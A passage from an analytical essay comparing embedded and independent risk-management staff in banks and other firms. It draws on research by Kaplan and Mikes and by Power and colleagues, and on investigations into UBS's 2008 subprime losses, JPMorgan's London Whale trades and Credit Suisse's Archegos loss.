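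A bank can also notice missing information more easily than lost independence. Risk staff who receive a proposal an hour before the meeting know that it came late and can complain to the board. Risk staff who have adopted the business unit's outlook may not know that their judgement has changed, and their approvals look the same as a careful reviewer's. Supporters of separation would therefore rather have a reviewer who sometimes knows too little than one whose agreement they cannot interpret. This advantage disappears if the business stops sending proposals altogether, because the separate unit then has nothing to complain about and its silence is just as hard to interpret.

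## The case for mixing the two, and the view that authority matters more

Embedding risk staff and keeping them separate both have drawbacks, so many people who study risk functions reject a single answer. Some would choose based on the type of risk, and others think each firm has to find its own balance between closeness and independence. Still others doubt that placement matters much when traders have more power than the people who check them.

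### Matching the arrangement to the risk

In their 2012 article, Kaplan and Mikes described three roles for risk staff and linked each to a type of risk. Independent experts review projects from outside the project team, which suits the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where missions are dangerous but the dangers change slowly. Facilitators bring employees from different departments together to compare what they know, as Hydro One's chief risk officer did. This suits a company whose risks build up unnoticed from many small operating decisions. Embedded experts work beside the people who take the risks, which suits a bank whose position can change with a single trade.

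Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management—the Revealing Hand*, add the general rule that an organisation should review its risks about as often as those risks change. They compare seven organisations, including the toymaker LEGO.

| Organisation | How its risks change | How often it reviews them | What its risk staff can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Little after the first project meeting, when engineers already know most of a mission's risks | Formal reviews once or twice a year | They influence which projects go ahead and how much money each holds in reserve |
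| Hydro One | Continually, with demand, regulation, interest rates and equipment | Workshops all year, and talks with each senior executive twice a year | Nothing formally, but managers use the results to set priorities |
| LEGO | Continually, with children's tastes and the shops available to sell toys | Scenario workshops linked to the annual plan | Nothing formally, but the workshops feed into planning |
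| JP Morgan Private Bank | Hourly, or from one trade to the next | Frequent talks with traders and weekly meetings on investments | They challenge decisions but do not make them |

The laboratory adopted its approach after losing two Mars spacecraft in 1999. One disappeared as it went into orbit because engineers had calculated its navigation in feet and pounds instead of metric units. The other probably fell the last 40 metres to the surface after a software fault shut off its descent rocket too early. Quality staff had worked through checklists and missed errors of this kind. The laboratory then hired Gentry Lee, a veteran aerospace engineer, who had each project list all its risks at the start, plan for each one and track how the plan changed. Lee thought the engineers, who had been top students and were used to being right, had to get comfortable thinking about what could go wrong.

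Kaplan and Mikes call the laboratory's reviewers independent experts in the 2012 article, but describe its risk function as a "business partner" in the 2016 paper. Both descriptions fit, because the reviewers work outside the project teams but know enough engineering to dispute a design and have a say in whether a mission launches. A reviewer who doesn't report to the team's manager can therefore still have the knowledge and influence that people expect from embedding.

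Kaplan and Mikes picked organisations whose risk systems had lasted at least five years and had the active support of top management, so their cases do not show how the same arrangements work without that support, or how many organisations tried them and gave up. In *Towards a Contingency Theory of Enterprise Risk Management*, Mikes and Kaplan draw on a ten-year field project with more than 250 interviews to argue that good practice depends on circumstances, including the type of risk. Their view is a reasonable hypothesis supported by well-chosen examples, but they describe earlier research on the effects of risk management as inconsistent and inconclusive, and they hope other researchers will test whether a better match between risks and methods brings better results.

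Another difficulty is that one organisation can have both fast and slow risks. Prices on a trading desk change by the minute, but the standards a bank applies to borrowers may slip over several years, as in the "condition creep" at Bank D. Kaplan and Mikes note that managers under pressure get used to small departures from the rules and begin to treat warning signs as normal. An embedded risk manager who sees each small change may get used to the changes too. A reviewer who comes twice a year is more likely to notice how far the standards have slipped, but would miss a position that a trader opened and closed between reviews.

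### Two risk groups in one bank

Some banks therefore employ both kinds of risk staff. Kaplan and Mikes found this at JP Morgan Private Bank, a corporate bank they call Wellfleet, and Saxon Bank. A central group oversaw the business independently and checked that it followed the rules. A separate group of experienced risk managers worked inside the businesses and advised them as their risks changed. Saxon's chief risk officer had inherited a department "so independent as to be totally irrelevant", whose staff recorded risks and criticised the business after the event.

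Power and colleagues interviewed a manager who was making the same change at another bank. She and her operational risk team were moving into the first line, where they would work much like in-house consultants, while the bank set up a separate oversight group at its international headquarters. She looked forward to challenging decisions as they happened, and had noticed that departments reported losses and near misses more readily where contact was frequent. One large global bank wanted to divide its risk function between the first and second lines and give each part its own reporting line, but its lead supervisor vetoed the separate reporting lines.

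A simple calculation shows what a bank might gain from having both groups. To stop a bad trade, a risk manager has to understand it in time, be willing to object and win the argument. Suppose an embedded risk manager understands 90% of bad trades in time, objects to half of those and wins 40% of the arguments. That manager stops 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18% of bad trades. Suppose a separate risk manager understands only half of bad trades in time but objects to 90% of those, and also wins 40% of the arguments. That manager stops 18% too. If the embedded manager passes on everything they learn and the separate manager decides whether to object, together they stop 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 32%.

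These figures are invented, and the gain depends on the embedded manager reporting doubtful trades. A manager who has come to see a trade as normal has no reason to report it. Each group may also check less carefully because it expects the other to catch mistakes. In the 2012 article, Kaplan and Mikes hold the senior risk officer, and ultimately the chief executive, responsible for keeping embedded staff from adopting the business unit's outlook, so their solution needs someone above both groups who wants to hear the warnings.

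### How British banks and insurers strike the balance

Power and colleagues found that firms often strike a balance between closeness and independence without realising it, and urge them to choose that balance deliberately. They met more than sixty people, most of them senior risk staff, at sixteen organisations, including banks, insurers and consultancies. Nearly all the risk staff wanted to become partners of the business, whether as trusted advisers or by training its employees.

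The advisers, whom the researchers call "partnership builders", wanted seats on the committees where managers make business decisions, partly because a separate risk committee may discuss the same issues as the management committee and confuse people. They also had to show that they were worth listening to. One had a two-hour monthly slot with the group's top executives and once cancelled it because nothing was important enough to take up their time.

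The trainers, or "partnering overseers", tried instead to bring the business closer to the risk function. One bank's chief risk officer opened a "risk academy" for employees outside the risk function and wanted everyone to feel like the bank's chief risk officer. Such training teaches the business about risk without moving any risk staff, so it fits more easily with the second line's independence. It is visible and quick to introduce, but its effects may fade if nobody continues it. Partnership building may last longer, but it depends on the personal relationships of a few people.

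In *Navigating Institutional Complexity*, Palermo, Power and Ashby (2017) followed one insurer, called Alpha, from the same research project. Its risk function had little standing or influence at first. Managers responded with new policies, a database of losses, compulsory training for directors and a web game about risk decisions that some employees loved and others found childish. The new policies' effectiveness was then questioned in an internal presentation. In late 2012 a single risk manager took over the work, which in 2013 consisted mainly of networking and conversation. It later shifted towards formal measures linked to employees' incentives.

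Other firms in the project also came to rely more on formal tools such as surveys. Risk staff had criticized these tools but needed to show boards and regulators that they were doing something. A survey produces a document and a score, while a good conversation with an underwriter (the person who decides which risks an insurer accepts) usually leaves no record. Firms may therefore cut back on close contact, even if it works, because its effects are hard to prove.

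Risk staff also disagreed about how much contact they wanted. Power and colleagues call one group "enthusiasts", who trusted regular face-to-face conversation more than formal reports. The "realists" valued contact too, but worried that it could slow decisions, blur responsibility and lead risk staff to side with the business units. The researchers surveyed two insurers, asking employees how often they had dealt with colleagues over a month, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (daily). Employees outside the risk function gave the following average answers.

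| | Contact with the group risk team | Contact with the local risk team |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer 1, where enthusiasts were common | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Insurer 2, where realists were common | 1.9 | 3.3 |

At both insurers, employees dealt with the local risk team more often than with the central one. Proximity seems to play a part. Some of Insurer 1's risk teams sat near front-line staff, and one participant said that much of the drop in contact as the firm grew had happened "overnight when we moved buildings". The figures do not show whether the contact was useful. An underwriter who asks for advice and one whom auditors visit unannounced could report the same amount of contact, yet employees at Insurer 1 thought it mattered a great deal who started the conversation.

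The complaints about too much contact came from Insurer 2. Managers there said people habitually involved everyone in even minor decisions because, after some bad experiences, they did not want to be accountable for anything others had not signed off. One participant said, in effect, that gathering a group was a good way to avoid deciding. Insurer 2's business staff had much less contact with risk staff than Insurer 1's did, so such contact can hardly have been the main cause. The complaint is better evidence against decisions by consensus than against embedding.

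A more direct objection is that responsibility becomes blurred. One interviewee asked who should be held responsible when something goes wrong, and thought risk directors might be blamed for losses although they receive little of the reward for profits. Some firms appoint local "risk champions", business employees who are not risk specialists but help their colleagues apply the firm's risk rules. Champions seem an inexpensive way to gain the benefits of embedding, but one chief risk officer said that business staff often respond, "Oh we can relax now", because they expect the champion to deal with risk for them. Giving more employees a formal role in risk may therefore reduce the number who feel responsible for it.

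Staff at one airline in the study placed great weight on contact with the business and were not worried that safety staff might go native. Several members of its safety department were former pilots, and some still flew. When the department wanted to observe a pilot during a flight, it sent one of the pilot's colleagues instead of an investigator and learned more that way. Power and colleagues suggest that the danger of going native matters less when safety staff and the business have the same objectives, so closeness may be less dangerous in an airline than at a trading desk. A pilot has every reason to want a safe flight, whereas a trader can earn a bonus this year from a position that loses the bank money later.

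The airline's investigators also rarely met front-line staff in person. A computer system flagged unusual events, and investigators mostly went online to contact the people who had reported them. Risk staff can therefore stay in contact with the front line without working close to it, at least where people are willing to report what happened.

Power and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which approach to contact works better. None of the firms they studied measured how often its risk staff and business staff dealt with each other, so the firms lacked the data to compare contact with later losses.

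### When traders have more power than risk staff

*The paradoxes of risk management in the banking sector* (Lim, Woods and colleagues, 2017) examines the relationship between a bank's front office, which trades and invests, and its back office, which includes the control staff. Regulators had tried to make the risk function more independent of the business by changing its place in the organisation. The paper concludes that these reforms failed to correct a "critical imbalance of power", because the trading and investment functions continued to dominate the control functions.

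Lim and Humphrey, in *The Never-Ending Appeal of Risk Management*, an earlier conference paper, had asked whether reforms and better techniques would address such imbalances, ignore them or possibly make them worse. The later study traces the problem to paradoxes, which are conflicting demands that an organisation cannot settle for good by choosing one. The central conflict in a bank is between the market, which rewards profit, and regulators, who require control. Researchers who use this theory distinguish several smaller paradoxes that follow from such a conflict:

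- In a performance paradox, people judge the same work by conflicting goals. A bank may expect a risk manager to help the business grow and also to hold it back.
- In a learning paradox, an organisation has to rely on what it already knows while giving some of it up, as when a bank's models do not suit a new product.
- In a belonging paradox, people feel loyal to groups that want different things. A risk manager may want the traders' acceptance and also the respect of other risk staff.

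Moving a risk manager's desk or changing the reporting line does not remove any of these conflicts. Lim and colleagues found that some banks responded to the conflicts passively and others actively, depending on their culture and how they judged performance. They recommend paying more attention to how people behave and less to standards for how a risk function should look.

The calculation above shows why authority could matter more than placement. If risk managers won 80% of their arguments instead of 40%, an embedded manager or a separate one would stop 36% of bad trades alone, more than the two together would stop at 40%. If risk managers almost never won, none of the arrangements would achieve much. One example is HBOS, a British bank that needed a bailout in the crisis. Power and colleagues cite a parliamentary inquiry's finding that the bank's central risk function and apparently strong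 governance did nothing to prevent disaster.

Kaplan and Mikes come to a similar conclusion from studies of disasters. They argue that organisations usually have warning signs beforehand but fail to act on them. Before both space shuttle accidents, the people in charge discussed ambiguous warnings and did not act, so a reviewer who knew more about the problem might still have failed to persuade them.

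It is hard to say where a risk manager's power comes from, but some of it comes from top managers' support, which varies over time. Gentry Lee believed he had received the authority and money to change how the Jet Propulsion Laboratory handled risk only because of NASA's catastrophic failures. A former chief risk officer of Infosys, an Indian software services company, told Kaplan and Mikes that everyone manages risk in bad times, and that the strong test is whether top managers support their risk staff in good times.

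Supporters of separation can reply that independence is one source of authority. In their view, rules on pay, dismissal and access to the board matter most in good times, because they leave a risk officer some power even after the chief executive has lost interest. Lim and colleagues' finding counts against the idea that structural independence is enough, but it does not show that independence is useless or that embedding would have worked better. A trading desk that dominates a separate risk department would probably find it even easier to dominate a risk manager who works for the head of the desk.

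Risk staff can also have influence with little formal power, as Hydro One's workshops show. Kaplan and Mikes think this approach works best in companies that face many kinds of risk and where no single technical expertise is essential. They suggest that calls to put risk officers among a company's top executives could be misguided. But Hydro One's top management supported the workshops, and its managers were not earning bonuses from the risks they described. The case shows that a risk officer does not always need a veto, but it is less useful as a guide for a bank where the people taking the risks want to keep them.

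Banks can also give control staff final authority over one important question. At Goldman Sachs, according to its chief risk officer and chief accounting officer, financial controllers decided what a position was worth, and traders could not overrule them. Risk staff still worked closely with the accountants and traders. A trader who has to record a loss on the day it occurs has a weaker case for keeping the position, even if the risk manager cannot order its sale. This suggests that a bank can combine close contact with authority, provided it decides in advance which judgements the business cannot make.

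### Where the views disagree

All sides accept that a risk manager needs knowledge, willingness and influence. They disagree about how contact with the business affects a reviewer's judgement, what reviewers lose by keeping their distance and whether a time limit on contact can provide the benefits of both.

Supporters of close contact think that long acquaintance sharpens judgement. Bank E's chief credit officer, for example, claimed to be able to tell when bankers were likely to mislead. Auditors use the term "familiarity threat" for the danger that long or close contact makes a reviewer too sympathetic or trusting. Interviews are a poor way to settle this, because reviewers who had become too sympathetic or trusting would probably describe themselves as well informed. Comparing the faults that reviewers find in similar work after short and long contact would provide better evidence.

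The cause of reviewers' leniency matters as well as its extent. If they become lenient because the business sets their pay, a bank can leave them on the trading desk and have someone else appraise them. That will not help much if they become lenient because they like the traders and have learned to see trades as the traders do.

Data feeds and expert analysts could make up for some of the information that reviewers lose by working at a distance from the business, but they would not make the business listen to a reviewer it hardly knows. To know how much it loses through that distance, a bank would have to measure both how many problems its reviewers find and how often the business acts on them.

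Time limits appeal to people who accept both concerns. A reviewer could join a team for long enough to learn its work and leave before becoming too attached to it. This works if reviewers learn the work before they start to sympathize with the team. A three-year limit would make sense if a reviewer needed six months to understand a desk and five years to start thinking like its traders. It would come too late if that sympathy developed in the first few months, and too early if understanding the desk took four years.

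A time limit also gives reviewers less reason to please the team's manager, since they will soon leave. But reviewers on short postings are likely to leave before a rare loss occurs, so the limit may weaken their sense of responsibility.

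## What UBS's 2008 report shows about risk control's dependence on the business

After a large loss, investigators can compare what people believed with what they did, which gives them better evidence than interviews alone about whether risk staff had adopted the views of the business they checked. UBS, a large Swiss bank, investigated itself after the American mortgage market collapsed in 2007, and the Swiss banking supervisor followed with its own inquiry. UBS's risk staff had often answered partly to the heads of the businesses they checked, which seems to support separation, though many people with no ties to UBS's trading desks made much the same mistake.

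### Fifty billion dollars of "safe" securities

UBS's investment bank bought securities backed by American home loans, packaged them and sold the packages to investors. Many of the loans were subprime, meaning the borrowers were less likely to repay. UBS (2010) explained the packaging in a later review for its shareholders. A bank first pools mortgages and sells slices of the pool. The top slice, typically about 80% of the pool, is the last to bear losses and gets the best credit rating, AAA. The bank then pools low-rated slices, typically BBB, from many such securities and slices that pool again to make a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), like those at the essayist's bank. Bankers called the top slice, typically 50–60% of the CDO, "super senior" because it ranked above even the other AAA slices.

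Suppose that in each mortgage pool a cushion absorbs the first 10% of losses and the BBB slice absorbs the next 4%. If a pool loses 10%, its BBB slice is untouched, and if it loses 14%, the slice is worthless. Now suppose a bank builds a CDO from the BBB slices of many such pools and divides it into two halves, with the lower half absorbing losses first. If every pool loses 12%, the lower half is gone and the top half is still whole. At 13% the top half has lost half its value, and at 14% it has lost everything. The top half is safe as long as only a few pools do badly, but a nationwide fall in house prices damages them all at once.

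Super-senior slices paid so little interest that few outside investors wanted them, so UBS's CDO desk, which built the packages, kept them. *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's public summary of its inquiry, describes this as a carry trade, which means borrowing at a low rate to hold something that pays slightly more. UBS's excellent credit rating let it borrow at low rates, and it lent the money to its trading desks without adding a charge for the risks they took.

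A small margin earns much money only on a very large holding. If the desk earned a hypothetical 0.2 percentage points more than it paid for its funding, $50 billion of slices would bring in $100 million a year. The holding grew in the first half of 2007 and reached about $50 billion before the crisis began.

### The losses

On 6 August 2007, UBS's top executives and chairman learned how serious the problem was, and the bank first warned investors eight days later. Published totals for the losses differ mainly because they end at different dates. According to the trade-press article *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the bank wrote down $18.7 billion for 2007 and another $19 billion in the first three months of 2008. UBS (2008) reported about $5.1 billion in losses and write-downs for the second quarter. These add up to the $42.8 billion that the Commission gives for the period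 to mid-2008. By the end of 2009, the bank's write-downs since mid-2007 exceeded 50 billion Swiss francs, most of them connected with the crisis.

Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs* attributes most of the 2007 losses to three businesses. The table combines the Commission's figures with those in UBS's 2010 review.

| Business | What it held | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| CDO desk | Super-senior slices, and securities waiting to be packaged | $21.7 billion on the super-senior slices alone, to mid-2008 |
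| Dillon Read Capital Management, which invested for clients and for UBS itself | Mortgage securities, many of them low-rated | About 22% of the total to mid-2008, or $9.4 billion |
| Foreign Exchange/Cash Collateral Trading, which managed the bank's spare cash | AAA securities backed by mortgages and other loans | About 10% of the 2007 total, or $1.9 billion |

The Commission also gives a combined loss of about $21.1 billion for Dillon Read and the cash-management business. That figure and the $21.7 billion lost on super-senior slices add up to the whole $42.8 billion. The $21.1 billion therefore probably includes losses on the securities waiting to be packaged, which UBS counted among the main sources of loss.

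### What the risk controllers relied on

At UBS, "risk managers" were people in the business who were accountable for a risk, and "risk controllers" were the second-line staff who oversaw them. In an undated presentation on operational risk, UBS described risk control as independent oversight but "not a police force". Before the crisis, many controllers had the head of the business as their line manager, while a specialist in the risk function supervised their technical work. JP Morgan Private Bank had a similar arrangement.

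UBS gave the Swiss Commission a confidential report of about 700 pages in April 2008. Two weeks later, it published a summary of about 50 pages, the *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs*. According to AFP's *UBS explains huge subprime losses* (2008), UBS used the summary to fault its market risk controllers for not sufficiently "challenging" the CDO desk even as the desk's subprime holdings grew significantly.

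The Commission offered a partial explanation. Traders pressed the controllers every day for quick decisions in their favour and were frustrated by refusals and delays. The business saw the checks as tedious and obstructive, and controllers apparently tended to carry them out "as speedily and sparingly as possible". The Commission said this "may have at least partially" made the controls less effective, but it did not say how many controllers behaved this way or which checks they shortened.

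UBS also approved CDO deals one at a time and at a fairly late stage. The desk hedged some of its super-senior slices with contracts that would pay out if the slices lost value, and it asked for approval of each contract only when it already held the slices. The Commission suggested that approval of the slices themselves may by then have been a "fait accompli". A controller who objected at that point would have been asking the desk to get rid of something it owned, perhaps at a loss, rather than to forgo a purchase.

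UBS had a different procedure for new types of business, which would have made controllers consider the whole strategy in advance. The Commission thought this procedure suited the hedging contracts better, given their volume, and said it might have led to a limit on them. UBS was preparing such a review in mid-2007 when the market collapsed.

UBS limited its desks mainly by value-at-risk. Super-senior slices added little to it because the bank's models mostly used the previous five years of data, a calm period for markets, and the slices had the highest possible rating. A desk could therefore add billions of dollars of them without getting much closer to its limit. Most of the businesses had no dollar limit. In March 2007 a senior risk committee turned down, for the time being, a proposal for fixed limits on how much each business could add to the bank's balance sheet. Managers in the bond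 business were planning further growth, and a strategy paper from the end of May concluded that this would need much higher value-at-risk limits. A year later UBS had taken its American mortgage positions out of the daily calculation. In a passage quoted in *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, the bank said value-at-risk was not "an appropriate risk control tool" for assets that were so hard to sell.

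UBS's reports to senior managers left out hedged slices, treating them as fully protected even though some of the contracts covered only the first 2–4% of losses. UBS wrote down about 43% of its $50 billion super-senior holding. At that rate, a $1 billion slice with 3% protection would lose $430 million, of which the contract would cover $30 million, but the reports would have shown no exposure. Some of the other protection came from specialist insurers, and UBS did not allow for these insurers becoming less able to pay as the CDOs they had insured lost value.

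Controllers also shared some of the traders' beliefs. The cash-management business assumed that it could sell its AAA securities within a month at an acceptable price. The control staff accepted this, and UBS later wrote down $1.99 billion on the securities. The CDO desk was also convinced that it could sell or hedge its $50 billion of slices at short notice. UBS had discarded harsher assumptions in its risk models as unrealistic, and the Commission found that the bank's top bodies had not sufficiently challenged its stress tests.

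UBS traders valued their own positions each day, and a unit in the finance department checked these values periodically. At Goldman Sachs, by contrast, financial controllers had the final say over what a position was worth. UBS's top managers also relied on assurances from the heads of the businesses that risks in the mortgage market were under control.

### Captured, or as mistaken as everyone else

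Much of this looks like capture, meaning that the business had come to dominate the people who were supposed to check it. The head of a business was often the controllers' line manager, traders complained when decisions were slow or negative, and the desk could present its purchases as settled. The bank was also trying hard to catch up with its rivals in bonds. Its pay system rewarded revenue without properly considering the risk behind it, and UBS admitted that it could hardly ever recover bonuses it had paid. A controller who questioned AAA securities would therefore have annoyed a powerful business for no obvious benefit.

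The Commission found no evidence that controllers had recognised the risks and deliberately ignored them. It also did not find that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just to earn larger bonuses. The people who built up the positions believed the bank was well protected and kept adding super-senior slices in the second quarter of 2007. These findings count against collusion, but the controllers could still have gone native, since that would mean sincerely sharing the desk's beliefs.

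A better test is how people outside the desk's influence judged the same securities. The rating agencies gave them their top grade. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch also kept super-senior slices, and both lost more in the crisis than UBS. UBS's external auditor did not object to how the bank valued its subprime positions in 2006 and 2007, and both the Swiss Commission and the Federal Reserve considered its risk controls adequate. The Commission acknowledged that supervisors had also failed to see the danger in time, which gave it some reason to describe the mistake as universal. Still, none of these outsiders reported to the head of a UBS trading business, so that reporting line cannot explain their misjudgment.

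UBS could also refuse risks that it recognised. It repeatedly rejected the investment bank's requests for higher limits and for particular leveraged finance deals, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. UBS had lost heavily on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, and had since preferred securities it thought it could sell easily to loans it could not. Its trust in tradable, highly rated securities therefore came partly from its own history of caution, not only from a persuasive trading desk. The Commission does not say who refused the leveraged finance requests, so these decisions may show the independence of senior committees more than that of the controllers who dealt with traders every day.

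However, a mistake that everyone shared cannot explain why UBS lost far more than most of its competitors. Some of them had begun to reduce their mortgage business in the third quarter of 2006, when UBS was still expanding. The bank's cheap internal funding, its lack of dollar limits and the way it divided the work help to explain the difference. Several of its businesses bought American mortgage securities independently and assessed the same risks by different methods, and nobody combined the results for the whole bank.

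Other parts of UBS had useful information. A bond research group, separate from the investment bank's daily trading, published reports on the subprime market and gave investors a telephone presentation entitled "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?". From early 2007 its analysts stressed the question of whether models or a market index gave the right price for subprime securities. A controller who followed this work could have concluded that the market was getting worse, but the work would not have directly exposed the error about the super-senior slices, because the researchers did not expect AAA securities to suffer and gave no warning about them.

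Internal auditors came closer to identifying that error. While analysing the losses at Dillon Read, whose closure UBS announced in May 2007, they told a senior risk committee that AAA-rated CDO slices could behave differently from other AAA debt, quickly becoming unsafe as the slices beneath them were wiped out. The investigators found no sign that anyone followed up on this warning. The committee did ask for a detailed analysis of whether the investment bank had similar risks, but the results arrived only after the crisis had begun. Independence gave the auditors no advantage in their routine work. They had repeatedly criticised how the investment bank handled approvals, but none of their many reviews of it warned about subprime securities.

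Controllers completely independent of the desk would probably still have accepted the AAA ratings, since nearly everyone else did. Suppose only 2% of them had understood what was wrong with the slices, 90% of those had been willing to object, and those who objected had a 40% chance of winning the argument. By the earlier calculation, the chance of stopping the trade would have been 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.4, or less than 1%.

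Independence might have helped more with the size of the holding. Controllers with less to fear from the business could have insisted on approving the strategy before the desk bought the slices, and on a dollar limit. Setting a limit does not require foreseeing what will go wrong. If UBS had held only $10 billion of the super-senior slices, the same 43% loss would have come to about $4.3 billion instead of $21.7 billion.

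There is reason for caution about how much the investigations could establish. UBS's general counsel and internal audit department prepared the bank's report with help from outside lawyers and accountants, so the auditors were partly examining the failure of their own controls. The report did not weigh the causes against each other or try to establish individual responsibility. The Commission relied partly on the bank's findings, but also made its own inquiries and questioned the people responsible. In 2010, UBS said it would not sue its former managers, partly because doing so would seriously weaken its position in pending lawsuits. A bank in that situation has an interest in describing the failure as a shared error rather than personal fault.

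### One boss for each risk officer

After the crisis, UBS removed the double reporting line. Each business's chief risk officer now reported only to the group's chief risk officer, and the risk function operated independently of the businesses. UBS also introduced balance-sheet limits, charged its businesses for funding according to risk, and gave the board's risk committee the final decision on new kinds of business.

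Until July 2008, a small group around the chairman was responsible for the bank's risk profile and audits. FinanceAsia reported that the shareholder group Ethos objected because the chairman, Marcel Ospel, was also supporting major client transactions, which seemed to conflict with the group's oversight role. UBS then replaced the group with board committees, including a new risk committee made up only of independent directors.

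The new reporting line was meant to remedy the capture of risk controllers by the business, while the balance-sheet limits and a common method of measuring risk would have helped even if no controller had been captured. Because UBS introduced them together and also cut back trading with its own money, its later results cannot show how much each change achieved. The later trading losses at JPMorgan and Credit Suisse are a better test of how closeness to the business affects risk control, because risk staff there could see far more of the danger beforehand.

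## Two later trading losses with risk staff close to the desk

UBS's risk staff had made the same mistake as most of the financial world. Risk staff at JPMorgan in 2012 and Credit Suisse in 2021 had much clearer warnings, because the positions that caused the losses had exceeded the banks' own limits for months. Both banks had one group of risk staff close to the traders and another elsewhere in the bank. Investigators with access to internal emails could trace what each group did with the warnings.

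### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested roughly $350 billion in deposits that the bank had not lent out. A small group in London ran a portfolio of credit derivatives for the office. These are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies seem to repay their debts. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the portfolio in its March 2013 report *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, named after one of the traders, whom the press called the "London Whale". The face value of the contracts grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012, and the portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

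Until early 2012, the office's most senior risk manager answered mainly to its head, Ina Drew, and only secondarily to the bank's chief risk officer. The office then got its first chief risk officer, who had previously worked on strategy there and was still learning the job while the traders built up the positions.

In January 2013, a task force of JPMorgan managers reported on the losses. It found that the office had long had too few risk staff and that some lacked the necessary skills. At least some of the risk staff did not consider themselves independent enough of the business and did not feel able to ask hard questions or take their concerns to the firm-wide risk function. The office's risk committee seldom met, and nobody from outside the office regularly attended.

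The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning thresholds in the first four months of 2012. The bank often responded by changing the limit or the measurement. In mid-January the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit of $125 million. Chief executive Jamie Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer approved a temporary limit of $140 million. At the end of the month the office adopted a new model, and its reported value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not cut their positions.

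Part of the fall came from a spreadsheet error. To measure how far a rate had moved, the model was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. For a rate that rose from 1.0% to 1.2%, the correct result was 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 18%, but the spreadsheet gave 0.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 9%. The mistake made the market look about half as volatile as it was.

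A model review group outside the office had approved the new model. Despite this separation, the task force found some evidence that the group hurried its review because the office was pressing for approval, and thought the group might have become more willing to overlook the model's flaws.

Another calculation, in late February, indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. The office's senior market risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage". By April the portfolio had exceeded a different limit, on its sensitivity to small changes in the price of credit, by more than 1,000%.

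The firm-wide risk function knew about many of the breaches, and its head had approved the higher value-at-risk limit. It knew much less about the trades behind the figures and did not press the office to explain them. The task force blamed both the risk function and the office's managers for failing to make sure that the office's controls worked. It had concluded in an earlier summary, JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), that scrutiny had not kept pace with the office's activities.

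Drew ordered the traders to stop on 23 March. In late April the bank sent senior risk staff from outside the office to examine the positions, and on 10 May it told investors about a loss of $2 billion. These outside staff could apparently understand the portfolio once they looked closely, so their distance from the desk seems to have mattered less than their earlier lack of attention.

The task force's account calls for some caution because the bank's managers were judging their own colleagues and superiors. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, pointed out that the task force's views on Dimon matched his own conclusions about himself, though the task force also said he could have better tested what people told him. Its finding that controls were weak has more support. Two federal supervisors issued orders against the bank in January 2013, and JPMorgan Chase said that many of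 the changes they required were consistent with the task force's recommendations.

### Archegos and the two risk teams at Credit Suisse

Archegos was the private investment firm of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It dealt with Credit Suisse's Prime Services business, which lends to hedge funds and similar investors. Much of its trading was in swaps. In a share swap, the bank pays the client if a share's price rises and the client pays the bank if it falls, so the client can bet on the share without buying it. The bank usually buys the share to cover itself, but it can still lose money if the price drops and the client cannot pay, so it asks for a deposit, called margin.

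In 2019 Archegos asked for lower margins, and Credit Suisse cut the margin on its swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The bank also fixed this deposit in dollars when each swap began. Archegos would deposit $7.5 million on a $100 million position, and if the shares doubled in value, the same deposit would cover 3.75% of the position. Archegos's main shares rose steeply, then fell in the week of 22 March 2021. Archegos could not pay, and the bank lost about $5.5 billion.

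The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. Its lawyers and their advisers held more than 80 interviews and published their findings that July as Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). Two teams shared the job of controlling the risk:

- Prime Services Risk, which this section calls the desk team, belonged to the business. Its head reported to the head of Prime Services. The team approved margins, ran stress tests and talked to clients.
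- Credit Risk Management, here the credit team, belonged to the independent second line. It gave each client a credit rating and set the limits that the business had to respect.

Each team had information that the other lacked. The desk team could see each position and was in regular contact with Archegos. The credit team had to ask the desk team for details or special stress tests, because its own main data system showed only total holdings. The credit team knew how much money Archegos had and what it held at other banks, but could give the desk team only rough indications, because traders might have used the details to make money. The desk team faced no such restriction and sent the credit team a weekly report on Archegos.

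Both teams saw the danger despite these gaps. In April 2020 the credit team told the desk team that Archegos's "potential exposure", an estimate of what the bank could lose if the client defaulted, was more than ten times its $20 million limit. The desk team replied that it was comfortable with the margins. Both teams had come to distrust the exposure estimates after a change in the bank's model produced some faulty results.

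Stress tests, which both teams trusted more, showed the same danger. In July the estimated loss in a severe market crash, after deducting margin, reached $828 million, against a limit of $250 million. The desk team suggested a new margin formula. The credit team took 19 days to reply that it was sensible, and the bank never introduced it.

In late August the credit team insisted that Archegos should not add to its holdings at existing margins. The head of the desk team then asked to test the portfolio against a milder shock, in which shares in developed markets fell by 20% instead of 30%. The credit team agreed, but Archegos was still over its limit under the milder test. For a client holding $5 billion of shares against a $500 million deposit, the change would halve the bank's reported potential loss, from $1 billion to $500 million.

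The desk team also encouraged Archegos to bet against the market, which improved its stress-test results because the tests modelled all shares in a market as falling together. A client with $1 billion in one company and a $1 billion bet against the market appears to lose nothing in such a test, but it loses $300 million if only that company's shares fall by 30%.

### Why neither team acted

On 3 September 2020 the credit team's analyst for Archegos warned a supervisor that the desk team was no longer reliable. The analyst wrote that the people who would have resisted a salesperson's request for low margins had left and that "the team is run by a salesperson learning the role". The supervisor agreed, but when the credit team followed up, the desk team said it was making progress. Five days later the business renewed six Archegos swaps for two years at the old margin.

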